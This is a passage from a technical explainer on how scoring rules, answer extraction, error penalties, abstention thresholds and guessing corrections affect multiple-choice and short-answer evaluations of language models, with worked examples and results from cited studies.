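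xFinder tends to make the opposite mistake to pattern search: it finds answers that aren't there. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line named another. The larger xFinder marked only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. On 1,000 responses that argued for several options, it did so for 10.9%.

In another test, the "response" listed all the options and stated that one was correct, without specifying which. The larger xFinder still reported a choice for 59% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68% of those choices matched the key. It had apparently solved the questions itself. An extraction model can therefore cause a non-answer to be counted as correct (C), giving the tested model credit for the extractor's knowledge.

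Extraction can also cause a correct answer to be scored as incorrect. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared pattern search with the judgments of a large language model, which agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, pattern search lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its ranking by almost 18 places. Only 0.5 points of that drop came from failure to find an answer. The rest came from final answers that the program found but failed to match to the key. A three-way count would have put those responses in I, so a low U does not guarantee that the extraction worked.

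### Why option probabilities produce no non-answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but scoring by option probabilities considers only the option letters:

choice = the option c with the largest P(c | question, options, "Answer:").

Suppose a model is about to write "I don't know". It gives the token "I" a probability of 90%, and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 1%, 4%, 2% and 3%. The evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so it records B. This method records a choice for every item, so U is zero and coverage is 100%.

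According to *Look at the Text* (2024), ranking the options was reasonable for earlier models such as the original GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) still uses a version of this method because it needs no answer extraction and gives the same result every time.

The choice recorded from letter probabilities may not be the one the model would give a user. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the written answer on MMLU for six models. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed on 51.4% of the questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by probabilities and 41.0% by text. For Mixtral 8x7B, they differed on 9.0%, and the two accuracies were nearly equal. Llama 2 7B also refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its written responses scored zero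 there, while the probability method still recorded a choice for each question.

For newer models, the two methods' scores can differ even more, and either method can give the higher score. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. The two methods therefore rank the models in opposite order. The researchers conclude that neither method is better in general, because the two measure different things.

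A related method turns each option into a full statement and selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested this with 95 models on ten datasets and found that the results diverged systematically from prompted answers. Because one statement always ranks first, this method can't produce a non-answer either, so counting non-answers requires collecting written responses.

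### Eight responses under two rules

This invented item shows how much the scoring rule matters. The question is "Which substance releases a toxic gas when mixed with household bleach?", and the options are (A) table salt, (B) ammonia, (C) baking soda and (D) water. The correct answer is B, and the prompt includes an instruction to reply with "Answer:" and a letter.

The strict rule accepts a response only if it begins with "Answer:" and an option letter. The lenient rule takes the first standalone capital letter from A to D anywhere in the response. If there is no such letter, it searches for the wording of an option. The second column shows how a careful human reader would classify each response.

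| Response | Human reader | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: B" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Probably B, but I can't be sure." | Correct | Non-answer | Correct |
| "I can't help with making toxic gas. The answer is B, so keep it away from bleach." | Correct | Non-answer | Correct |
| "Ammonia" | Correct | Non-answer | Correct |
| "I don't know." | Non-answer | Non-answer | Non-answer |
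| "It's either B or C." | Non-answer | Non-answer | Correct |
| "Answer: C. Ammonia" | Non-answer | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "A toxic gas forms when bleach reacts with" | Non-answer | Non-answer | Incorrect |

"Probably B" is an answer because the model names only one option. The third response is worded as a refusal but still chooses B, so it counts as correct. An evaluator who studies refusals should record that wording separately, since a score of "correct" doesn't show it. "Ammonia" is also an answer, because it makes the choice clear even though it ignores the requested format.

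In "Answer: C. Ammonia", the letter and the text point to different options. The readers in the MMLU-Redux study treated such responses as having no valid answer. The last response stops mid-sentence, but the lenient rule counts it as a choice of table salt because the program mistakes the English word "A" for an option letter.

| | C | I | U | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
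| Human reader | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Strict rule | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Lenient rule | 5 | 2 | 1 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 71% |

The model seems to answer rarely under the strict rule and often under the lenient one. Both rules report wrong answers, although the human reader finds none. The lenient rule's accuracy also depends on incidental wording. If the model had written "either C or B", the rule would have recorded option C, and accuracy would have fallen to 50%. That would match the human reader's accuracy, but the rule would still count three of the reader's non-answers as wrong, making I 3 instead of 0.

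## Penalties for wrong answers and when abstaining pays

An evaluator can combine the three counts into one score by setting an error penalty, L, which is the number of points a wrong answer loses. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a non-answer earns 0, the total score is C − L × I. L also determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the model's best option has probability p of being correct. If the model answers, its expected score is

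p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when p is greater than L(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

The value t is the confidence threshold. Rearranging gives the penalty that produces a chosen threshold, L = t / (1 − t).

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
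| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer if the penalty is 0, 1 or 3, and abstain if it is 9.

Plain accuracy, in the first row, has a threshold of zero, in line with the earlier theorem that abstaining is never the best choice under accuracy. Abstaining on an item with k options loses at least 1/k of a point on average, because the options' probabilities add up to 1 and so at least one of them is 1/k or more. On a four-option item, the loss is at least a quarter of a point.

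Researchers write the same rule on different scales. Kalai and colleagues describe it to models as a reward for abstaining: a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The best decision is the same on both scales, but the scores differ widely. If t is 90% and a model gets 40 of 100 items right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 50 unanswered, its total is 85 on the first scale and −5 on the second.

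| Scale | Score per item | Score for abstaining on everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Penalty: 1, 0, −9 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Abstention reward: 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Shifted: 0.1, 0, −0.9 | −0.05 | 0 |

A score of 0.85 sounds good, but the model would have done better by saying nothing. The reason is that only 80% of its answers were right, which is below the threshold of 90%. On the penalty scale,

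score per item = coverage × (selective accuracy − t) / (1 − t),

so a model beats constant abstention only if its selective accuracy is above t.

The threshold rule helps only if the model's own estimate of p is roughly right. A model with 95% confidence in its answers but 70% accuracy will answer when L is 9 and lose 2 points per answer on average.

### Negative marking and the 1/k floor

Negative marking sets the penalty at 1/(k − 1), the deduction in the school formula described earlier. On a four-option item the penalty is a third of a point. A random guess is right once in four tries, so it gains 1/4 and loses 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, for an average of zero. Putting this penalty into the threshold formula gives

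t = [1/(k − 1)] / [1 + 1/(k − 1)] = 1/k.

Suppose a question has k options, and a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1/(k − 1) and an abstention 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining if the chosen option has a probability above 1/k, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. If a model's probabilities add up to 1, its most likely option always has a probability of at least 1/k, so by those probabilities abstaining is never better than choosing that option. For example, if the model gives four options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, choosing the first has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6/3 = 0.2. If it gives each option 25%, it can only guess blindly, and its expected score is 0, the same as for abstaining.

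Doubts about the item don't change this, because the score depends on the answer key, which lists one of the k options even if the question is flawed. A model can still do worse than chance on items whose distractors exploit common misconceptions, and it then loses points by answering. But if it could detect that its first choice was right less than 1/k of the time, it would do better to pick another option.

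Abstaining is worthwhile only when the penalty L is larger than 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. On a four-option item with L = 1, for example, a model should abstain when its best option has a probability between 25% and 50%.

Exam designers and researchers sometimes treat negative marking as a test of whether someone knows when to skip a question. On single-answer questions, India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, awards 3 marks for a correct answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so random guessing among four options scores zero on average. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) gave GPT-4 the marking scheme and allowed it to skip questions. Its total on the multiple-choice questions, some of which had several correct options and a different scheme, fell from 308 marks to 198. It gained fewer marks (404, down from 489) and lost more (206, up from 181). Skipping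 alone can't increase the marks lost, so the longer prompt must also have changed some of GPT-4's answers.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Evaluators have usually applied error penalties in scoring without telling the model, so it could not adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule alongside the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA's free-response questions. Each model answered the questions with no stated rule, and again with the rule stated for L = 0, 1, 3 and 9.

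The researchers also tried to reduce errors with a consistency check. The model answered the question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two responses agreed. It gave the first response if they did and "I don't know" otherwise. When the stated penalty was zero, withholding an answer had no benefit, so the model instead picked the better of its two responses.

In the table, each cell shows the score per question without the check and then with it.

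| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

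The check lowered ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included the rule, the check raised the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence than the others, because at that penalty the check had become a choice between two answers. The check requires extra calls to the model, and the researchers didn't adjust the scores for them.

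Stating the rule in the prompt raised scores even without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. At L = 0, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 because the prompt now told it to guess.

The two columns without a stated rule score the same responses, so readers can use them to calculate the shares of correct, incorrect and non-answer responses. The score at L = 0 is the share correct, and subtracting the score at L = 1 from it gives the share incorrect.

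| Model | Correct / incorrect / non-answer, without the check | With the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

For GPT-5, the check withheld correct answers to 7% of the questions and wrong answers to 30%, so about 19% of the withheld answers were correct. By the threshold rule, withholding them raises the score whenever t is above about 19%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of correct answers among those withheld, at about 34%, which is still well below the 50% threshold set by L = 1.

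All four models had negative scores at the larger penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Their selective accuracy was below 75% when the prompt set a threshold of 75%, and below 90% when it set one of 90%. A higher threshold led to more abstentions in all cases but one, but the models still didn't abstain enough.

### When nobody states a threshold

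Chatbot users rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be, so a model that follows stated confidence thresholds perfectly on a test might still guess too readily in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use.

They reply that the right penalty depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. If an evaluator picks one penalty and keeps it hidden, a model can lose points by answering as if it were different. An overconfident or underconfident model may then outscore one that expresses its uncertainty well. Stating the penalty removes this ambiguity and lets the same model, like a student, guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do. They add that tests without a stated penalty could measure how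 well a model judges the seriousness of an error, but only if someone could assign a suitable penalty to each situation, which is difficult.

This reply justifies stated rules as a test of whether users and developers can control a model's guessing, but it leaves open what threshold the model applies when the prompt doesn't specify one, as is the case for most users. Evaluators can estimate that threshold separately with a method from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which uses 1,000 four-option questions. The researchers recorded each model's confidence in a first pass. They then asked the same questions again, allowing the model to abstain and advising it only that it is better to be safe than sorry. They fitted a curve for the probability of abstaining at each confidence level, accounting for question difficulty. The model's implicit threshold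 is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer and to abstain.

### Stated rewards on multiple-choice questions

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adapt to a stated scoring rule on four-option questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU and GPQA. The prompt gave the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, which always earned 0. The model could refuse by replying with the letter N, and most of these refusals were abstentions in the sense used earlier.

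The researchers used four pairs of rewards and penalties. Under two of them, with thresholds of 80% and 89%, a model should be cautious about answering. The other two have thresholds of 20% and 11%, below the 25% floor, so a coherent model should answer every question. The table shows the average scores of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on GPQA. The researchers divided each score by the points for a correct answer, which puts all four settings on the penalty scale.

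| Points for right / wrong | L | t | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Three separate prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 / −8 | 8 | 89% | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| 1 / −4 | 4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| 4 / −1 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 8 / −1 | 0.125 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Stating the rule made little difference. At the highest penalty, it raised the average score by 0.19 points per question but still left it 3.47 points below what the models would have earned by always abstaining. At the two low penalties, it slightly lowered scores because the models declined some questions they should have answered.

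The failure was clearer in an extreme setting where a correct answer earned no points and a wrong one lost points. Answering could never raise the score, yet the models declined only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. Wu and colleagues then removed the questions and posed the same choice as a pure gamble with four equally likely options. The models declined that gamble 93% to 99% of the time, so they could evidently recognize a bad bet when there was no question to answer.

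The researchers suggest that models struggle to combine three skills: answering the question, estimating confidence and working out expected value. They therefore gave each skill its own prompt and passed the result of each step to the next. This helped a great deal at high penalties (see the last column of the table), while putting the same three steps into a single prompt didn't help consistently. Models also calculated expected values much more often with separate prompts. In one example the researchers quote, a model that skipped the calculation was 95% confident but declined to answer because a loss of 8 points seemed too large. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it should have answered.

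Separate prompts lowered scores at low penalties, again because models declined too often. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline when the threshold is below the chance level.

Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed a similar pattern on GPQA. At the highest penalty, stating the rule changed o3-mini's score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. Using separate prompts raised the scores substantially, to −0.52 and −0.23, but both models would still have done better by declining every question. All the models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may respond better to a stated rule, as the four in the SimpleQA experiment did to some extent.

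### Wording can matter more than the threshold

A model that abstains more when the prompt states a penalty may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these effects by testing 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 short-answer questions. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, and some added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

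| Prompt | Average abstention at t = 50% | At t = 75% | At t = 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule plus the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line increased abstention by about 70 percentage points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. Without the line, raising the threshold slightly reduced abstention. Other wording changes also had large effects. Two paraphrases of the rule with a 75% threshold produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and permitting the model to abstain with no threshold produced 55%.

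Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. A model that compared a fixed confidence with the threshold would never decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the models made at least one such reversal on an average of 13.5% of the items, and one version did so on 40%. Some reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may itself have changed the model's confidence.

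The high abstention rates with the extra line are harder to interpret. Moon found that these models had better information about their own answers than their decisions suggested, although abstaining so often could be rational if a model thought it had less than a 50% chance on nearly every question. The experiment asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the result into a realistic probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. With this method and a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models decided for themselves with the extra line, they answered only 7% of the questions.

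An external threshold guarantees that coverage won't rise as the threshold rises, but it doesn't guarantee a good score. When Moon set the conversion using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to a harder one, the score at a 75% threshold was lower than abstaining on every question would have earned. A model trained to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but over 90% when asked to reply in a few words.

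Models of up to 32 billion parameters also barely responded to the threshold when the prompt had the extra line. The experiment didn't include frontier models. Moon cites a test of larger models by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in which abstention rose with the stated threshold but didn't match it. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at a threshold of 10%. A coherent model would never abstain at that threshold on a multiple-choice item with fewer than ten options.

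The abstention rate at a single penalty can't show that the model is responding to the penalty, so an evaluator who states a penalty should test at least two values with otherwise identical wording.

### Six alternative schemes and 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* compared accuracy with six scoring schemes from education, using 31 models and 1,000 questions sampled from each of ARC (grade-school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each prompt explained the scheme to the model. The last column shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models matched the ranking by accuracy on ARC, where 1 means an identical order.

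| Scheme | What the model does | How it earns points | Agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Negative marking | Picks an option or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(k − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | Picks an option and a confidence level | 1 or 0 at low confidence, 2 or −2 at medium, 3 or −6 at high | 0.95 |
| Personal point allocation | Gives every option a probability | More for probabilities closer to the truth | 0.86 |
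| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | More for fewer attempts | 0.86 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Share of distractors listed, or 0 if the list includes the correct option | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | 1/(k − 1) for each distractor, −1 for the correct option | 0.80 |

Merely rewording the accuracy prompt gave an agreement of 0.93, so negative marking changed the ranking no more than a paraphrase did. There is a simple reason for this. If a model answers everything and has accuracy A, its score under negative marking is

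A − (1 − A)/(k − 1) = (kA − 1)/(k − 1).

This always rises with A, so models that answer everything keep the same order. Only abstentions and changed answers can reorder them.

Confidence-based marking also has thresholds, although it has no option to abstain. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected scores at low, medium and high confidence are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6. Medium confidence is the best choice when p is between about 67% and 80%, and high confidence is best above 80%. An unsure model can answer at low confidence without risking any points.

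The other schemes changed the ranking more because they test different abilities, such as ruling out distractors. Answer-until-correct scoring often produced the ranking closest to that of LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the responses they prefer. On SuperGPQA, however, it used about 28 times as many input tokens as the accuracy test.

Abstention rates varied widely even though the rankings hardly changed, with Command-R+ abstaining often and GPT-5 models rarely. The 1/k argument implies that no model could gain by abstaining. The published MMLU scores allow a rough test of this, because MMLU items have four options. The third column of the next table shows the score each model would earn by answering everything, calculated from its accuracy using the formula above.

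| Model | Accuracy | Expected if it answered everything | Actual score under negative marking | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.920 | +0.003 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.867 | 0.823 | 0.767 | −0.056 |
| Command-R+ | 0.751 | 0.668 | 0.618 | −0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.754 | 0.672 | 0.736 | +0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.689 | 0.585 | 0.796 | +0.211 |

Command-R+ scored 0.618, about 50 points per 1,000 questions below its expected score if it had answered everything. Abstaining probably caused the loss. If half of its withheld answers would have been right, each abstention lowered its score by a third of a point on average, and abstaining on 15% of the questions would account for the whole loss. Its accuracy was almost the same with the reworded prompt, at 0.756, so the model wasn't especially sensitive to wording.

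The prompt may have encouraged this mistake. It told models to abstain if they were "not confident", but under the scoring rule it gave, abstaining never beats the best guess. A model that followed the instruction literally would therefore lose points.

Llama 3.1 405B shows the limits of this comparison. It scored higher under negative marking than on accuracy, which is impossible for a single set of responses because a penalty can only lower a score. Either the model answered differently under the two prompts, or the scoring program read more of its answers correctly under negative marking. Just rewording the accuracy prompt raised its accuracy from 0.689 to 0.794, so the original accuracy was probably too low. All the prompts asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and formatting errors may be part of the explanation. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.002 on MMLU when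 it had to give a probability for each option, which also looks like a formatting failure.

For 22 of the 31 models, the score under negative marking was within 0.02 of the score expected from answering everything, which is consistent with the finding that most models rarely abstained on MMLU. But a few models changed rank by many places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15th to 24th, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 28th to 19th. Command-R+, the most frequent abstainer, fell only from 27th to 28th, because few models had similar scores.

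### What a penalized total hides

A penalty makes the score depend on wrong answers, but different counts of correct, incorrect and unanswered items can still produce the same score. For example, three invented models, each tested on 100 four-option items, get the same score under negative marking.

| | Correct (C) | Incorrect (I) | Non-answers (U) | C − I/3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model P | 70 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
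| Model Q | 65 | 15 | 20 | 60 |
| Model R | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

A reader who sees only the total of 60 can't tell that Model P gave 30 wrong answers and Model R gave none.

The tie also depends on the penalty. With L = 0, Model P leads by 70 to 60. With L = 1, Model R leads by 60 to 40, and with L = 9, by 60 to −200. In general, two models tie when

L = (difference in C) / (difference in I),

which for Models P and R is 10/30, or one third. The model with more correct and more incorrect answers wins at lower penalties, and the more cautious model wins at higher ones. Someone who knows the counts can find this break-even point and compare it with the cost of an error in their own work.

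Readers can also work out the counts from two totals with different penalties, as in the SimpleQA experiment, but only if both totals score the same responses. A model may respond differently to each penalty stated in the prompt, so evaluators need to report C, I and U separately for every penalty they test. For the same reason, rescoring old responses with a new penalty may give a lower score than the model would have earned if the prompt had stated that penalty.

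## How the number of options changes the reading

The same counts of right, wrong and unanswered items can point to different amounts of knowledge, depending on how many options each item has. Suppose a model gets 550 of 1,000 items right, gets 150 wrong and leaves 300 unanswered. If the items have two options each, the 150 wrong answers suggest that about 150 of the right ones were lucky guesses. If the items have ten options, they suggest only about 17 lucky guesses, because a blind guess is right one time in ten.

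### The correction for guessing

Assume that a model either knows an item and answers it correctly, or has no idea. In the second case it declines or picks one of the k options uniformly at random. Let K be the number of items it knows and G the number on which it guesses. On average, G/k of the guesses are right and G(k − 1)/k are wrong. Since every wrong answer comes from a guess,

I = G(k − 1)/k, so G = kI/(k − 1).

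The number of lucky guesses is G/k = I/(k − 1). Subtracting it from the correct answers leaves the items that the model knew:

K = C − I/(k − 1).

Negative marking uses the same expression as a score, but here it is an estimate of knowledge.

| Options (k) | Guesses (G) | Lucky guesses | Known items (K) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 400 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 | 167 | 17 | 533 |

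Accuracy is 55% and selective accuracy 79% in every row, so neither ratio reflects the difference.

If a model answers every item, accuracy alone is enough for the estimate:

K/N = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Benchmarks whose items have different numbers of options apply versions of this formula to each item. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual arts, calls its version chance-adjusted accuracy, and *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, calls its version normalized accuracy.

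The accuracy formula underestimates the number of known items when a model declines some, because it deducts 1/(k − 1) for each non-answer as well as each wrong answer, although declining an item can't produce a correct guess. For the model above, which has 300 non-answers, the formula gives 100 known items instead of 400 with two options, missing three quarters of them. It gives 400 instead of 500 with four options, and 500 instead of 533 with ten.

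### What abstaining costs at each option count

Consider a model that knows half the items. Its accuracy depends on what it does with the other half.

| Options | Accuracy if it abstains | Accuracy if it guesses | Cost of abstaining |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 4 | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| 100 | 50% | 50.5% | 0.5 points |

On a test with k options per item, a model that knows a share s of the items gains (1 − s)/k in accuracy, on average, by guessing on the rest. Weak models on tests with few options therefore lose the most accuracy by abstaining.

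The points a model gives up by abstaining instead of guessing can reverse a ranking. On a two-option test, a model that knows 70% of the items and abstains on the rest scores 70%, while a model that knows 50% and guesses on the rest scores 75% on average. With four options, the guessing model's average falls to 62.5%, so the abstaining model ranks higher. The correction for guessing gives the two models average scores of 70% and 50% regardless of the number of options.

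### How many items a precise estimate needs

Guessing also adds noise, since some models guess luckily and others don't. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance variation in an estimate. Each item adds 1, −1/(k − 1) or 0 to K, and the standard error of K/N is the standard deviation of these contributions divided by √N. With c = C/N and i = I/N,

standard error = √{[c + i/(k − 1)² − (c − i/(k − 1))²] / N}.

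For the model with 550 correct answers, this is 2.3 percentage points with two options, 1.8 with four and 1.6 with ten.

If a model knows a share s of the items and guesses on all the others, the formula becomes

standard error = √{(1 − s)[s + 1/(k − 1)] / N}.

The next table applies it to a model that knows half the items.

| Options | Standard error with 1,000 items | Items needed for a standard error of 2 points |
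|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.7 points | 1,875 |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 1,042 |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 764 |
| 100 | 1.6 points | 638 |

A two-option test needs about 2.5 times as many items as a ten-option test for the same precision. The ratio is about 5 for a model that can answer a tenth of the items without guessing and about 1.9 for one that can answer nine tenths. Increasing the number of options from ten to 100 saves far fewer items than increasing it from two to ten. If the model abstained instead of guessing, 625 items would be enough at any option count, because there would be no lucky guesses to correct for.

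All of these figures rely on guesses being right 1/k of the time.

### Why real guesses beat 1/k

Educational researchers have long doubted that assumption. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, traces the two-option version of the correction to 1920 and reports frequent criticism since. Examinees often have partial knowledge of an item, and they also make mistakes for reasons other than guessing, such as miscopying an answer onto the answer sheet.

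These two problems bias K in opposite directions. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on each of 200 items and guesses between the other two. It gets about 100 right and 100 wrong. The correction deducts 100/3 ≈ 33 and counts the remaining 67 lucky guesses as knowledge. If guesses succeed at a rate g, the proper deduction is I × g/(1 − g), which equals I/(k − 1) only when g is 1/k. On a ten-option item with eight absurd distractors, g is about 1/2 rather than 1/10.

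The correction for guessing deducts too much from a model that never guesses but makes 150 algebra slips. None of its correct answers were lucky guesses, but the correction subtracts some of them as if they were.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) gives direct evidence that models' wrong answers aren't uniform guesses. Recording which distractor a model picked, as well as whether it answered correctly, increased the Fisher information per item by 101% on average, with a gain on every benchmark tested. Fisher information measures how precisely responses determine a model's ability. If wrong answers were uniform guesses, the choice of distractor would not add any.

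Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe the success rate of flawed reasoning as a mixture:

P(right option | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)b + λ/k.

Here λ is the weight of pure guessing, and b is how often the model's other leanings lead it to the right option. Adding options reduces only the last term, while tempting distractors reduce b.

Adding options and using more tempting distractors both greatly reduced the share of responses that reached the right option through flawed reasoning. On questions from MMLU-Pro, the share was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. On four-option medical questions, replacing weak distractors with more tempting ones lowered it from 26.0% to 11.0%. A language model judged the reasoning, and people checked its judgments. The samples were small, at 400 and 200 pairs of responses, and came from two models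 with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Answering from the options alone

A model can sometimes pick the right answer without reading the question, because the correct option looks different from the others. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the correct option from the options alone, and tested it on items it had not seen in training. The last column of the table applies the correction for guessing to their results.

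| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Share "known" after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

After correction for guessing, a model trained to answer from the options alone, without seeing the questions, appears to know a third of MMLU-Pro. It did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and MMLU has four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional distractors, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make it easier to pick the right answer without the question.

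These results show how much information the options contain, which may be more than an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may ignore cues in the options. Still, 23% is more than twice the chance level. If a model could solve half of MMLU-Pro and got 23% of the rest right from the options, it would score 61.5%. Abstaining on the rest would then lower its score by 11.5 points, instead of the 5 in the earlier table.

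The options also help a model that does read the question. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically work out their own answer first. If it isn't among the options, they can tell they made a mistake, and they try again or check each option in turn.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) defines "exploitation" as the accuracy a model gains from seeing the options, beyond what random guessing would give. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from the GPQA Diamond items that people judged answerable without them, accuracy fell by over 20%, and the best models scored 60%. Guessing among four options on the 40% they missed would have added only 10 points. Some of the remaining gain may come from partial knowledge, since recognizing an answer is easier than producing it.

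### Five experiments that changed the option count

Comparing scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro can't isolate the effect of the option count, because the questions in MMLU-Pro are also harder. Five experiments used the same questions and varied the options.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of 4 to 100 Korean sentences. They placed each of 30 faulty sentences in 1,000 random lists of every size.

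In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested Laya with 2 to 35 options on tasks that included sorting support tickets by topic and staff requests by department. Laya is a decision encoder, a small network that reads a text, a question and a list of labels, and returns a probability for each label. It isn't a chat model.

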